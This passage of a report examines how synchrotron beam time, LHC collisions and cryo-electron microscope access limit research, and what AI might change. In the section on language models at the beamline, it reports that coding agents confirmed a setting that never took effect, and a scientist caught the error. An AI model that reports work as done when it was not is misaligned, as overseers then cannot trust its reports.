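Part of the reason is that brightness depends on the size and spread of the beam as well as the number of X-rays. According to the American Physical Society's *2025 Newsletter* (2025), the upgraded Advanced Photon Source delivers the same number of X-rays per second as the old one at a photon energy of 30,000 electronvolts. They come from a source ten times smaller and spread about five times less horizontally, which makes the beam about 50 times brighter. This greatly helps a team that focuses X-rays onto a tiny grain, but a team that lights up a whole centimetre of steel gains almost nothing, because it could already use all the X-rays from the old source.

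Where brighter beams do shorten exposures, they make automating the other steps much more valuable. As an invented example, suppose each sample needs 8 minutes of exposure and 2 minutes for swapping and alignment. If exposures become a hundred times shorter, each sample takes 2.08 minutes instead of 10, so the station handles only 4.8 times as many samples. A robot that halves the time for swapping and alignment would have raised output by 11% on the old ring, but it raises output by 93% on the new one.

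Radiation damage is another limit. X-rays break chemical bonds, and crystallographers generally stop before a frozen protein crystal has absorbed about 30 million joules per kilogram. A brighter beam delivers that dose sooner but does not increase the dose the crystal can tolerate. Detectors can also count only a limited number of X-rays per second. Stations that finish with each team sooner need more staff to train the next one.

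According to its own records, the ESRF allocated 14,752 shifts in 2017, on the old ring, and 14,223 in 2023, on the new one, a fall of 4%. Requested shifts fell by 20%. These figures suggest that the new ring has not made room for many more teams. Teams probably measure more samples in each shift, or samples they could not have measured before, but a count of shifts does not measure either.

### More hours, staff or stations

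The quickest way to serve more teams is to run the existing ring for longer. In the last run of 2025, the Advanced Photon Source (APS) scheduled 1,953 hours for users and delivered 95.4% of them, according to its *Summary of FY2026 Operational Statistics* (2026). Three such runs would fill 5,859 hours, or 67% of a year. Even a ring that never stopped would offer only about 50% more hours, and rings need weeks of maintenance. The US Department of Energy decides in each yearly budget how many APS hours to fund. A larger budget can add hours at every station within a year or so, faster than any construction project.

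Running a beamline for more hours requires more staff, because most visiting teams rely on the scientists who look after it. A station with beam but no staff produces little. Hiring takes months, but training a good beamline scientist takes years.

A new station takes longer and costs more, though much less than a new ring. For example, an early version of *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research* (Helmers and Overman, 2013) reports that Diamond's ring, buildings and first seven beamlines cost £263 million, while the next fifteen beamlines cost about £120 million, or about £8 million each. New stations also relieve shortages of the scarcest techniques more efficiently than extra hours for the whole ring.

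Choosing new beamlines is slow. The *Call for Pre-Proposals* from the National Synchrotron Light Source II (NSLS-II), near New York, describes how the facility does it. Researchers first submit an outline, and some may then write a full proposal. Outside panels review the full proposals, an advisory committee ranks them, and the facility's managers decide with the Department of Energy. Ideas that failed in the 2022–2023 round must go through the process again from the start.

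Over thirty years, the ESRF has grown from 15 beamlines at its opening to 45. Proposals rose nearly as much, from 792 in 1995 to 2,200 in 2024 (ATTRACT), so competition for time eased little.

### How Diamond changed research nearby

A new synchrotron can also change how many people do research. This effect is hard to measure because governments tend to put big machines where science is already strong and would have grown anyway. *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research* (Helmers and Overman, 2017) gets around this problem by using a political dispute over where to build Diamond, a British synchrotron. The government first planned to build it at Daresbury in Cheshire, next to an older synchrotron, but in 2000 chose Harwell, near Oxford, about 215 kilometres away. Because Daresbury had been a serious candidate, the two economists could compare publications around the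 two sites before and after Diamond opened in January 2007.

Diamond raised the number of articles produced by scientists within 25 kilometres by about 11% over 2000–2010, according to the economists' summary for LSE. Some of the extra papers used the synchrotron, and the economists think the others came from researchers learning from one another. Most of the growth came from new scientists rather than existing ones who moved there, and individual scientists did not become noticeably more productive.

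The old synchrotron at Daresbury closed in August 2008, which may have reduced research around Daresbury and made Diamond's effect look larger. The data also stop about four years after Diamond opened, and a comparison between two places cannot show how much Britain's total output rose.

The result suggests that facility time and research labour are complements, as the low elasticities in Jones's models imply. When Britain added a machine, more people came to work near it. AI would create the reverse case, in which the number of researchers grows and the machine stays the same, and the Diamond result does not test that.

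### Letting a statistical model choose the next measurement

Many experiments map a sample point by point, for instance to find where the particles in a thin film line up. The simplest method is to measure a grid. A grid of 100 by 100 points at 10 seconds each takes 28 hours, or three and a half shifts, and much of that time is spent on regions where neighbouring points look alike.

An automated experiment replaces the grid with a loop:

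1. The instrument measures a few starting points.
2. A statistical model predicts the result at every unmeasured point and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. A program scores the unmeasured points by how useful a measurement there would be, and sends the instrument to the best one.
4. The model takes in the new result, and the loop repeats until time runs out or the map is good enough.

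The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby points tend to give similar results. With one exact measurement y, the prediction m and uncertainty s at a distance d are

m = y × k and s = √(1 − k²), where k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²).

Here ℓ is the distance over which the sample stays fairly similar, and results are in units of their typical spread around an average of zero. Suppose the first measurement gives y = 2, a strong signal, and the team wants the strongest signal in the sample. A common score adds the uncertainty to the prediction, with a weight that the team chooses:

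| Distance from the first point | Prediction | Uncertainty | Score with weight 1 | Score with weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ℓ | 1.76 | 0.47 | **2.24** | 3.18 |
| 1 ℓ | 1.21 | 0.80 | 2.01 | **3.60** |
| 3 ℓ | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 3.02 |

The instrument goes to the nearest of these three points if the weight is 1 and to the middle one if it is 3. A team that only wants a reliable map can ignore the prediction and measure where the uncertainty is largest, which here is the farthest point.

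In an experiment at NSLS-II, *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (2025) linked two beamlines so that results from one could guide measurements on the other. The software gave too much weight to promising spots, crowding its measurements near the edge of the sample and leaving other regions almost unexplored. The team discovered this during its allotted beam time. Measuring on a regular grid would have covered the whole sample, though it would have wasted time on uninteresting regions.

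Marcus Noack and colleagues reviewed the early experiments of this kind in 2021, with examples from facilities in the United States and France. The time saved depends on the sample. If its properties change slowly from place to place, measuring a tenth of the grid points may be enough, which would cut the measurement time from 28 hours to about 3. The model saves no time if every point differs from its neighbours, because it then cannot predict anything.

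### Language models at the beamline

Setting up such a loop used to require three specialists, one each for the instrument, the analysis and the statistics. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, gave most of that work to language-model agents at NSLS-II. One scientist described the goals in ordinary language, and the agents, running on the coding tool Claude Code, wrote and changed the programs. Established scientific software still moved the instrument, analysed the X-rays and ran the Gaussian process. The team used the system in three sessions with more than 50 active hours.

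Set-up at this beamline used to take about 6 hours. With the agents it took about 2, and the researchers estimate that a basic experiment would now take 1. They did not run the old and new methods side by side, and they tested their own system with a single scientist, so the exact speedup is uncertain. Changes during an experiment also became quicker. When the scientist asked for a new goal or search area, the altered loop made its first measurement a median of 22 minutes later.

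The agents made many mistakes, and people caught some important ones. In one case the agents set the minimum distance between points to 0.01 millimetres and confirmed the setting, but it never took effect. The scientist noticed because the points on the plotted map still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid.

Luthra and colleagues do not report that any of the saved time went to other users. It might not have, because four hours is only half a shift and the visiting team would naturally use it for more measurements. An average ESRF award in 2017 was about 115 hours, so a four-hour saving would be 3.5% of it. To give the saved time to other users, a facility would have to grant shorter awards or schedule several teams in one block. The ESRF already does something like this, with proposals that combine projects needing similar equipment to fill a week of 18 shifts.

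A larger gain may come from avoiding second visits. Before the agents were introduced, a team could wait months for its next session to make a complicated change to an experiment. If the team can make the change on the spot, it may not need to apply again, and another team can use the shifts it would have received. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

Other projects also save more staff time than beam time. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that cut the preparation time for an experiment at the ALS by a factor of about 100. But the experiment was a test of the accelerator, not a visiting team's experiment, and the time saved was in writing scripts, which needs no beam. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system,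 now being tested at an ALS beamline, that lets staff ask an agent to run scans or redesign the control panels.

At the APS, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) want AI agents to handle calibration, routine monitoring and familiar breakdowns so that scientists can think about the experiment. They write in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* that the motivation is "not simply to perform more measurements per hour". Giving agents this work would ease the staff shortage, which brighter beams make worse.

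Luthra and colleagues point out that agents can analyse data and write reports in parallel, while the instrument handles one sample at a time. Adding more agents would therefore not multiply the number of measurements. Measuring may also alter the sample, so the team can't always go back and try a different approach.

### What the Genesis Mission has delivered

The White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double American scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department also funds the country's main synchrotrons, so they are an obvious place to look for results.

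So far the mission has mainly brought them shared software and new projects. Berkeley Lab's *How a Machine Learning Pipeline Could Accelerate Innovation* describes SYNAPS-I, which will use shared AI models to analyse images from seven X-ray and neutron facilities. Berkeley Lab's *AI for Smarter, More Powerful, More Efficient Particle Accelerators* describes MOAT, which will help operators run accelerators. MOAT extends Hellert and colleagues' work at the ALS, which predates the mission. The department funded further projects in October 2026. SLAC, a national laboratory in California, will lead one on autonomous catalysis experiments and join eight others (SLAC, 2026).

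MOAT could add beam hours if it prevented breakdowns, but it could add only a few at a ring that already runs reliably. If the APS had lost no time in its last run of 2025, users would have received 4.8% more hours.

Faster analysis could matter more. SLAC's X-ray laser, which uses a straight accelerator instead of a ring, can fire up to a million pulses a second. AZoM's *DOE Genesis Mission Accelerates Scientific Breakthroughs Using Artificial Intelligence* quotes a SLAC director as saying that people cannot process the resulting data in real time. A team that sees its results only weeks later can't correct a bad experiment while it still has the beam. AI that analyses the data within minutes would raise the value of each hour of beam time, contrary to the pessimists' third premise.

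Some changes redistribute beam time among users without adding any. Alongside its Genesis proposals, NSLS-II has started a pilot programme that gives beam time from September 2026 to groups that agree to produce data suitable for training AI (NSLS-II's *Building the Synchrotron of Tomorrow*). Many researchers could later use those data without applying for beam time, but in the meantime other applicants have fewer shifts to compete for.

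Funding could also cause conflict. According to Zhang, mission leader Darío Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. If AI projects took money from running the light sources, the mission would reduce the beam time that its own software needs.

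## Better analysis and more collisions at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons at almost the speed of light in a 27-kilometre ring under the border between France and Switzerland. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, runs it. The two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, are detectors as big as buildings, each built around a point where the beams cross. Roughly 3,000 physicists share the data of each experiment, and their institutes help pay for and run the detector. Neither experiment grants hours to visiting teams. As with a public telescope archive, more people can analyse the data without leaving less for others, so these experiments have no oversubscription factor.

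The scarce quantity is integrated luminosity, which measures how many collisions a collider has delivered over a period. Physicists usually give it in inverse femtobarns (fb⁻¹). The expected number of events of a given type is the integrated luminosity multiplied by the cross-section, which measures how likely that type of event is. ATLAS and CMS each recorded about 140 fb⁻¹ between 2015 and 2018, and each should have about 3,000 fb⁻¹ when the LHC closes in 2041.

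Even that yields few examples of the rarest events. The LHC sometimes makes two Higgs bosons at once, and physicists want to study these pairs to learn how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with itself. *Machine Learning Solutions for High Energy Physics* (2019) gives a cross-section of about 40 femtobarns for the main way of making a pair. That means about 120,000 pairs per experiment by 2041, or one for every two trillion collisions. Only about 0.26% of them, or 310 pairs, decay into two bottom quarks and two photons, one of the clearest signatures, and the detector will miss some of those.

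Some teams at CERN do compete for beam time. The laboratory's older accelerators supply beams to researchers testing new detector parts, to many smaller experiments, and to a nuclear physics facility called ISOLDE. Committees review proposals for these experiments much as they do for telescopes. No ranking of the proposals could get applicants beam time at present, because these accelerators stopped for maintenance at the end of August 2026 and will restart gradually from mid-2028, according to CERN's *Long Shutdown 3*.

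### Choosing which collisions to keep

Bunches of protons cross inside each detector up to 40 million times a second. No experiment can store all the resulting data, so a system called the trigger selects which crossings to keep. In ATLAS and CMS it has two stages. Custom electronics first examine a coarse version of the data and must make their selection within microseconds, because the detector can hold the full record only that long. A large bank of computers then analyzes the selected crossings in more detail, usually for a fraction of a second each.

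| | Recent running | Planned after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings per second | up to 40 million | up to 40 million |
| Collisions per crossing | about 60 | 140–200 |
| Time for the first decision | 2.5–4 microseconds | 10–12.5 microseconds |
| Crossings kept by the first stage, per second | about 100,000 | 750,000 to 1 million |
| Crossings stored in full, per second | a few thousand | 7,500–10,000 |

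The experiments have therefore been storing data from roughly one crossing in 10,000. The trigger permanently discards the rest, so physicists can't search those collisions later for things they first ignored, as astronomers can with old images.

A conventional trigger keeps events that match a list of signatures, such as a very energetic electron, so it is likely to discard a new kind of event that matches none of them. In 2024 CMS began collecting data with AXOL1TL, a neural network in the first stage of its trigger. The network has learned what ordinary crossings look like and flags unusual ones within about 50 billionths of a second, so CMS can save events that match no listed signature.

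Unless the experiment buys more computers, every crossing that the network saves takes up storage that another could have used. Unusual events are also harder to interpret, because physicists have to work out what share of any new signal the network would have selected. CMS saves storage by keeping only a short summary of some crossings, and it records many more this way than it can store in full. LHCb, a smaller LHC experiment, has removed its hardware stage, so software now examines every crossing.

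Because of the trigger, it matters when research labour is available. AI researchers who arrived in 2035 could improve the trigger for later years, but they could not recover the collision data it discarded in 2031.

### How many collisions a better analysis is worth

Most searches at the LHC are limited by background, meaning ordinary events that look like the ones physicists want. If a search expects S signal events among B background events, and B is much larger, the expected significance in standard deviations is approximately

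Z = S / √B.

Suppose a search expects 100 signal events and 2,500 background events, so its significance Z is 100/√2,500 = 2. Twice as many collisions would give 200 signal and 5,000 background events, raising Z to 2.83. An analysis that kept all the signal but removed half the background would leave 100 and 1,250, which also gives 2.83. Significance grows with the square root of the number of collisions, the same rule as for telescope exposures, so an analysis that multiplies significance by some factor is equivalent to multiplying the number of collisions by that factor squared.

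By convention, physicists claim a discovery at 5 standard deviations, which a chance fluctuation of the background would reach about once in 3.5 million tries. *Higgs Physics at the HL-LHC and HE-LHC* (Cepeda, Gori and colleagues, 2019) forecast a combined significance of 4 standard deviations for Higgs pairs at the upgraded LHC if each experiment had 3,000 fb⁻¹ of data. *Highlights of the HL-LHC physics projections by ATLAS and CMS* (ATLAS and CMS Collaborations, 2025) forecast 7.2 for the same amount of data, or 7.6 if recent improvements in recognising particles carry over.

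Raising the expected significance from 4 to 7.2 standard deviations is equivalent to collecting 3.2 times as many collisions. With the older methods, each experiment would have needed about 9,700 fb⁻¹ to reach 7.2. The upgraded machine should take about eleven years to bring the total to 3,000 fb⁻¹, and at that pace the other 6,700 would take about 25 more. By the square-root rule, the older analysis would need 4,700 fb⁻¹ to reach the 5 standard deviations required for a discovery, which is more than the LHC will ever deliver, while the newer one needs about 1,450.

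The rule closely matches the detailed forecasts. From 2,000 to 3,000 fb⁻¹, it predicts a 22% rise, and the ATLAS and CMS Collaborations forecast 20%. For this measurement, then, extra research labour has clearly raised the value of each collision, contrary to the pessimists' third premise.

### How much of the gain came from machine learning

The two collaborations do not report machine learning's contribution separately, but they single out its use in identifying jets from bottom quarks. A jet is a narrow spray of particles, and jets from bottom quarks differ slightly from others. Physicists now identify them with graph neural networks, which treat the particles in a jet as connected points instead of reducing the jet to a few summary numbers. Most of the useful Higgs pairs decay into at least two bottom quarks, so better identification helps nearly every search for these pairs.

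The forecasts for each type of decay give some idea of where the gain comes from. In one search, both Higgs bosons decay into bottom quarks and move so fast that each pair of quarks merges into a single wide jet. Recognising such jets depends heavily on the new networks. If the searches are treated as independent, their combined significance is the square root of the sum of their squared significances, and leaving this search out lowers it from 7.2 to about 6.4. Including the search therefore has the same effect as collecting about a quarter more data. In a separate comparison, a 5% improvement in identifying bottom quarks and tau leptons (heavy relatives of the electron) raises the forecast from 7.2 to 7.6. This is equivalent to collecting 11% more data, which is more than twice the amount collected from 2015 to 2018.

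Part of the rise has little to do with machine learning. The 2025 forecast assumes for several searches that both experiments can match whichever of them does better. On their own projections, ATLAS would reach 4.3 and CMS 4.2, which combine to about 6.0:

| Forecast for 3,000 fb⁻¹ per experiment | Expected significance | Equivalent data, relative to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 2025, each experiment's own projections | 6.0 | 2.3 |
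| 2025, both match the better one | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 2025, with better particle identification | 7.6 | 3.6 |

The assumption is reasonable, because the experiments can copy each other's methods, but it raises the headline figure. The largest difference is in pairs that decay into two bottom quarks and two tau leptons, where ATLAS projects 3.5 and CMS 2.4. The collaborations attribute the weaker CMS result to the trigger it used between 2015 and 2018, which it has since improved. With the old trigger, CMS would need about twice as many collisions as ATLAS to do equally well, by the square-root rule.

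Some early forecasts were also too rough. *Machine Learning Solutions for High Energy Physics* cites an ATLAS estimate of 1.05 for pairs that decay into two bottom quarks and two photons, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 in the 2025 forecast. The old estimate came from preliminary simulations in which physicists blurred ideal particles to imitate a detector. A more realistic simulation could change the figure even without better analysis. Machine learning probably supplied a substantial part of the gain, but nobody has published a reliable percentage.

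Actual searches suggest that the improvement is continuing. *Searches for Resonant and Nonresonant Multi-Higgs Production in ATLAS and CMS* (Vourliotis, 2026) reports that an ATLAS search for the same decay had an expected significance of 1.01 with 308 fb⁻¹. By the square-root rule, this would rise to about 3.2 at 3,000 fb⁻¹, although systematic errors would reduce it.

Research labour also seems to be scarce enough to delay results. ATLAS and CMS did not combine their searches for Higgs pairs in the 2015–2018 data until 2026, more than seven years after the last of those collisions. They found that pairs form at most 2.5 times as often as theory predicts. Some of the delay came from calibration and from waiting for each experiment to finish its own work, but AI that wrote and checked analysis code could probably have shortened the delay. The LHC will produce no new collisions before 2030,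 so nearly all progress on its measurements until then has to come from analysing existing data.

### Where better analysis stops helping

More data reduces statistical (random) error, but not necessarily systematic error, which comes from sources such as an imperfectly calibrated detector. In the recent ATLAS search, the upward statistical error on the rate of Higgs pairs was 1.3 times the predicted rate, and the systematic error was 0.6 times. With 3,000 fb⁻¹ of data, the statistical error would shrink by a factor of about 3, to about 0.42. If the systematic error stayed at 0.6, the total error would shrink by a factor of only about 2, from 1.43 to 0.73. In practice, some systematic errors also shrink as physicists collect more data for calibration.

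For many measurements, uncertainty in the theory is a larger obstacle. Physicists can tell whether a particle behaves strangely only if they can calculate precisely how it should behave. Theory is the largest source of uncertainty in the forecasts for most of the Higgs boson's interactions with other particles, even though the ATLAS and CMS Collaborations assume that theorists will halve many of the theory uncertainties. These calculations don't require beam time, so a large supply of AI researchers could ease this limit directly.

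Higgs pairs also make better analysis look more effective than it usually is. The forecasts for two of the Higgs boson's rarer interactions improved by 30% from the previous round, but those for most others hardly changed. For events with three Higgs bosons, which are about 500 times rarer than pairs, even the full 3,000 fb⁻¹ would only exclude rates more than 86 times the predicted one. If that limit improved with the square root of the data, reaching the predicted rate would take about 7,400 times as many collisions, which is more data than any plausible advance in analysis could replace.

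There is also a mathematical limit to how much better analysis can achieve. For any set of measurements and any two precise hypotheses, the best possible statistical test compares how probable the measurements are under each hypothesis. Machine learning can come closer to the performance of this test but cannot exceed it. Nobody knows exactly how much improvement remains possible, because physicists cannot calculate these probabilities exactly for full detector data.

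The LHC's collision energy limits the mass of the particles it can create. Its protons have collided at up to 13.6 trillion electronvolts (TeV), and the upgrade is designed for 14. Each proton's energy is divided among its quarks and gluons, so the LHC cannot make new particles with masses close to 14 TeV. Heavier particles might slightly alter the behaviour of known ones, and better analysis could detect that, but studying the heavier particles directly would take a higher-energy machine.

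### The high-luminosity upgrade

CERN's governing Council approved the upgrade in 2016, with a budget of about 950 million Swiss francs for materials, excluding staff and the experiments' new detectors. In 2018, CERN still expected to finish by 2026, but it didn't switch the LHC off to install the new equipment until that year. The last beams circulated on 27 June, and the upgraded machine should start in June 2030, according to TechRadar's *The Large Hadron Collider is being taken apart to fit magnets* (2026). If it does, the upgrade will have taken 14 years from approval to operation, even though it reuses the existing tunnel.

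The upgrade squeezes the beams harder just before they meet, so that more protons collide in each crossing, but it hardly changes the energy. CERN expects a luminosity up to ten times the LHC's original design value. According to RMF24's *CERN wyłącza Wielki Zderzacz Hadronów. Nadchodzi HiLumi LHC* (2026), the detectors will have to cope with up to 200 collisions in each crossing, so the experiments are replacing their triggers too.

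The hardest parts to make have been the focusing magnets. The old ones use niobium-titanium, a superconductor that factories can draw into wire like copper. The new ones use niobium-tin, which works in stronger magnetic fields but becomes brittle once it has formed at about 650 °C. Technicians therefore wind each coil before heating it. Of 250 coils, 25 failed, one of them probably because of a trapped metal particle. The new magnets reach 11.3 tesla, about 40% more than the old ones, and no accelerator has run with niobium-tin focusing magnets before.

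Installation takes years even after the magnets are built. SciTechDaily's *The Disconnection of the Large Hadron Collider Has Begun* reports that teams began dismantling the old sections on 7 September 2026 and that the first new focusing magnet should reach the tunnel in early 2029. AI might help to spot bad coils earlier. But even if none of the 250 coils had failed, the programme would have saved only a tenth of them, and crews would still have to dismantle and rebuild 1.2 kilometres of the accelerator.

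### The proposed Future Circular Collider

CERN's preferred successor to the LHC is the Future Circular Collider, a ring 91 kilometres around that would house two machines, one after the other. The first, FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons, their antiparticles, at up to 0.365 TeV. This is far below the LHC's energy, but the collisions would be much cleaner, allowing very precise measurements of the Higgs boson. The second, FCC-hh, would collide protons at about 100 TeV, seven times the LHC's energy, according to Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026).

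On 22 May 2026 the Council updated the European Strategy for Particle Physics, which sets the field's priorities, and named FCC-ee as the preferred next project. The update did not approve construction. CERN (2026) says the Council should be able to decide on that by 2028, after CERN's managers have worked out a funding plan and France and Switzerland have consulted the public. The Council's president, Fountas (2026), writes in *Regrouping for success* that the vote for the update was unanimous. The strategy also names a reduced version of FCC-ee as the fallback if the full machine proves unaffordable.

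The machine would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs (€16 billion), roughly half of it for the tunnel. Builders would have to dig out around 16 million tonnes of material, according to Swissinfo's *Un anillo para descifrar el cosmos* (2026). *Πράσινο φως του CERN για τον αντικαταστάτη του Μεγάλου Επιταχυντή Αδρονίων (LHC)*, a Greek news report, says that CERN's own budget can cover only about half the cost. Fountas also counts €3 billion for the project in the European Union's draft budget and €860 million that private donors pledged in 2025. That leaves about €4 billion to find. The Greek report says the United States might contribute €1–3 billion, which would reduce the gap to €1–3 billion.

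None of the large sums is secure. In October 2026, negotiators proposed cutting the European Union's next research budget from €175 billion to €158 billion (Qazinform's *Over 70 Nobel laureates urge EU to boost research funding* (2026)), though this would not necessarily reduce the collider's share. Germany, CERN's largest funder, has expressed doubt that the project is affordable, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026). CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, has been visiting European capitals to win support (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026)).

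The Greek report describes some physicists who think the proposed collider would waste money, since the LHC has found no other new particle as important as the Higgs boson, and others who fear it would use up the field's funds for decades. *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) describes the funding as unsettled but goes too far in calling the science settled.

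In 1993 the United States Congress cancelled an earlier giant collider, the Superconducting Super Collider, because of its cost (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). Builders had already dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel in Texas for its 87-kilometre ring, which would have reached 40 TeV, nearly three times the LHC's energy.

### When a new energy range could open

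The energy of a proton ring depends on its size and on the strength of the magnets that bend the beam:

energy ∝ magnetic field × radius.

The LHC is designed to reach 14 TeV with magnets of 8.3 tesla. In a 91-kilometre ring, the same magnets would reach about 47 TeV if they filled the same share of the ring. CERN is developing 14-tesla magnets, which would raise that to about 80 TeV, and reaching 100 TeV would require nearly 18 tesla. Stronger magnets could also raise the energy in the LHC's existing tunnel. *Report on the Physics at the HL-LHC and Perspectives for the HE-LHC* (2019) considered a 27 TeV machine there, which by the same scaling would need magnets of about 16 tesla.

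Under CERN's plan, the first collisions above the LHC's energy would come in about 2080. FCC-ee would start in the mid-2040s by some accounts and in the late 2040s by Thomson's latest one, and would run for about 25 years before engineers could replace it with the proton machine. The 2080 estimate assumes that the replacement would take eight years, as it did when CERN closed an electron–positron collider in 2000 and started the LHC in the same tunnel in 2008.

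CERN could reach a new energy range sooner by building the proton machine first, but its Council did not support developing alternatives alongside the current design. Even with the proton machine first, the new tunnel would probably not be ready before the 2040s. The machine would need more than 4,400 bending magnets. If each had at least four coils, like those in the LHC, factories would have to make at least 17,600 coils, about 70 times as many as for the whole high-luminosity upgrade. So even if AI made magnet design quick and governments agreed to pay, a new energy range would be about twenty years away at best.

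## Expanding access to cryo-electron microscopes

A cryo-electron microscope reveals the shape of protein molecules by sending electrons through a thin frozen film that contains them. The best models cost millions of euros, so researchers share them, as they do telescopes. But manufacturers sell them to universities and companies, so capacity can grow one instrument at a time, within months or a few years, without a parliament having to approve a single huge machine.

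### From protein to structure

A project passes through four stages:

1. Researchers grow cells that make the protein and then purify it. This often takes weeks or months, because many proteins clump together or fall apart and the team has to try several versions.
2. They put a drop of about 3 microlitres on a small metal grid, blot most of it away and plunge the grid into liquid ethane. The water freezes too fast to form crystals. They then check under a microscope whether the particles are intact, well spaced and facing in different directions. *Cryo-electron microscopy-based drug design*, a 2024 review, puts this check at about an hour per grid.
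3. A high-end microscope photographs thousands of places on the best grids, usually over one to three days.
4. Software corrects the images for movement, finds the particles, discards bad ones and combines the rest into a three-dimensional map. Each exposure has to be weak because electrons destroy the protein, so a clear map needs many particles.

Researchers measure the sharpness of a map in ångströms (Å), or tenths of a nanometre. *An integrated workflow for structural virology with a 100 keV electron microscope* (Pathirage, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), by a Duke University team, compares maps of a coronavirus protein. The protein's helices looked like smooth tubes at 4.55 Å, and the side chains, which distinguish one amino acid from another, became visible at about 4 Å.

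### Price and delivery

Sorzano and Carazo (2026), in *Rational acquisition of laboratory equipment*, estimate what a top microscope costs over ten years:

| Item | Cost (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Purchase | 7.5 |
| Adapting the room | 0.25 |
| Maintenance, from the fifth year | 1.5 |
| Grids, liquid nitrogen and other supplies | 1.1 |
| Two members of staff | 1.5 |
| Replacing computers | 0.3 |
| Total | 12.15 |

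The purchase price of a cryo-electron microscope is less than a thousandth of what the Webb telescope cost. At 5,000 hours of use a year, the total cost is €243 an hour, or about €5,800 a day. Most academic users pay much less. Harvard Medical School's *Pricelist* gives a daily rate for its top microscope of $1,800 for members of its consortium and $2,400 for other academics.

Duke's microscope, a cheaper model, reached the university's warehouse in January 2023. Installation started in May, and the first users began training in September, eight months after delivery. That doesn't include the time needed to raise the money, order the microscope and manufacture it. Even if those steps took two years (a guess), the whole process would take less than three, compared with 16 for the Roman telescope.

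In Sorzano and Carazo's queueing model, adding a second microscope cuts the wait from about a month to 17 hours for 121 researchers who each want one day every three months. These figures fit microscopes that run every hour of the year. At the 5,000 hours a year used to calculate the costs, the wait would be about four months with one microscope and two weeks with two.

The number of microscopes has clearly grown, though reliable worldwide counts over time are hard to find. Around 2016, Cambridge had the only British cryo-EM group with its own Titan Krios, the standard top model. In July 2022, Noble announced the addition of 200 laboratories to a map of the world's instruments (*Map of Cryo-EM Worldwide*, 2022). Some of these had probably existed for years, so the addition reflects better record-keeping as well as growth.

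Laboratories that buy a microscope also need skilled staff to get results from it. *The cryo-EM revolution* called the instruments "finicky" in 2019 and warned that the necessary expertise was not widespread. Sorzano and Carazo calculate that removing one of the two staff members would cut the hourly cost by only about 6%, while breakdowns and poor operation could waste a much larger share of the microscope's time.

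### The American national centres

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up three national centres in 2018, in New York, at Stanford and in the Pacific Northwest. Their purpose under the founding call, NIH's *National Centers for Cryoelectron Microscopy (U24)*, was to increase research capacity and train a workforce. NIH (2018) expected to spend $129.5 million on the centres and on teaching materials. It announced the awards in May and expected the centres to offer limited services by the end of the year.

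*An introduction to national cryoEM center resources* (Zimanyi, 2026) describes access to the New York centre. Teams can apply at four deadlines a year. Outside reviewers score the proposals, and applicants receive the scores four to six weeks after the deadline. Staff then schedule sessions based on the scores and the instruments available. Frozen grids must arrive 2 to 2.5 weeks before a session, so a successful team could have data about two months after the deadline if a slot were free. The centre charges nothing for microscope time or training, and a proposal can remain active for up to two years.

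According to NCCAT, the New York centre, a proposal that receives no microscope time can stay under consideration, with an improved score, for up to two more rounds. After three rounds without time, the team has to submit a new proposal. The system works partly as a queue, whereas a rejected telescope proposal lapses.

The centres also try to make users less dependent on them. The New York centre offers 2 to 10 weeks of training for people who want to become independent users. Users earn "merit badges" by studying a standard procedure, passing a quiz and showing that they can do the task alone. The three centres recognise one another's badges, so a user who qualifies in New York doesn't have to prove the same skill again at Stanford.

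Demand for cryo-electron microscopes is harder to measure than demand for telescopes. Pathirage and colleagues say that access to top microscopes falls far short of demand and that waits are often long. Some of them are employees of Thermo Fisher, which makes the cheaper microscope they recommend. NIH RePORTER's *Pacific Northwest Center for Cryo-EM* also describes increasing demand, but it summarizes a successful grant application. A separate facility at the National Cancer Institute schedules sessions one to two months ahead, a short wait compared with a yearly call for proposals.

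The three centres' funding looks fairly secure in 2026. They began under NIH's Common Fund, which supports programmes for a limited period, and moved in 2024 to a permanent NIH institute, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS's *National Centers for Cryoelectron Microscopy (R24) Program Funded Centers*). NIH Common Fund's *Transformative CryoEM Programs* shows that their funding runs through spring 2029. The Pacific Northwest centre received $7.3 million in the 2024 fiscal year. The New York centre received $7.7 million (NIH's *NCCAT* (2024)), or about $1.9 million for each of its four Titan Krios microscopes, including the cost of training.

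Funding for cryo-electron tomography is less secure. This related method images molecules inside frozen cells by tilting the sample, and NIH supports separate centres for it. Their Common Fund money was due to end in summer 2026. NIH's *National Centers for Cryo-electron Tomography (cryoET)* (2026) invites applications for new awards, but the awards could not start before December 2026, and their number depends on NIH's budget.

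### Britain's centre at Diamond

Britain opened a national centre, eBIC, three years before the United States opened three of its own. It stands beside the Diamond synchrotron and adopted Diamond's system for sharing beam time. *A national facility for biological cryo-electron microscopy* describes a plan to run the centre around the clock, take applications every six months and have an independent panel judge them. Groups of researchers, usually from one institution, could manage a joint allocation, and urgent requests would go through a faster route.

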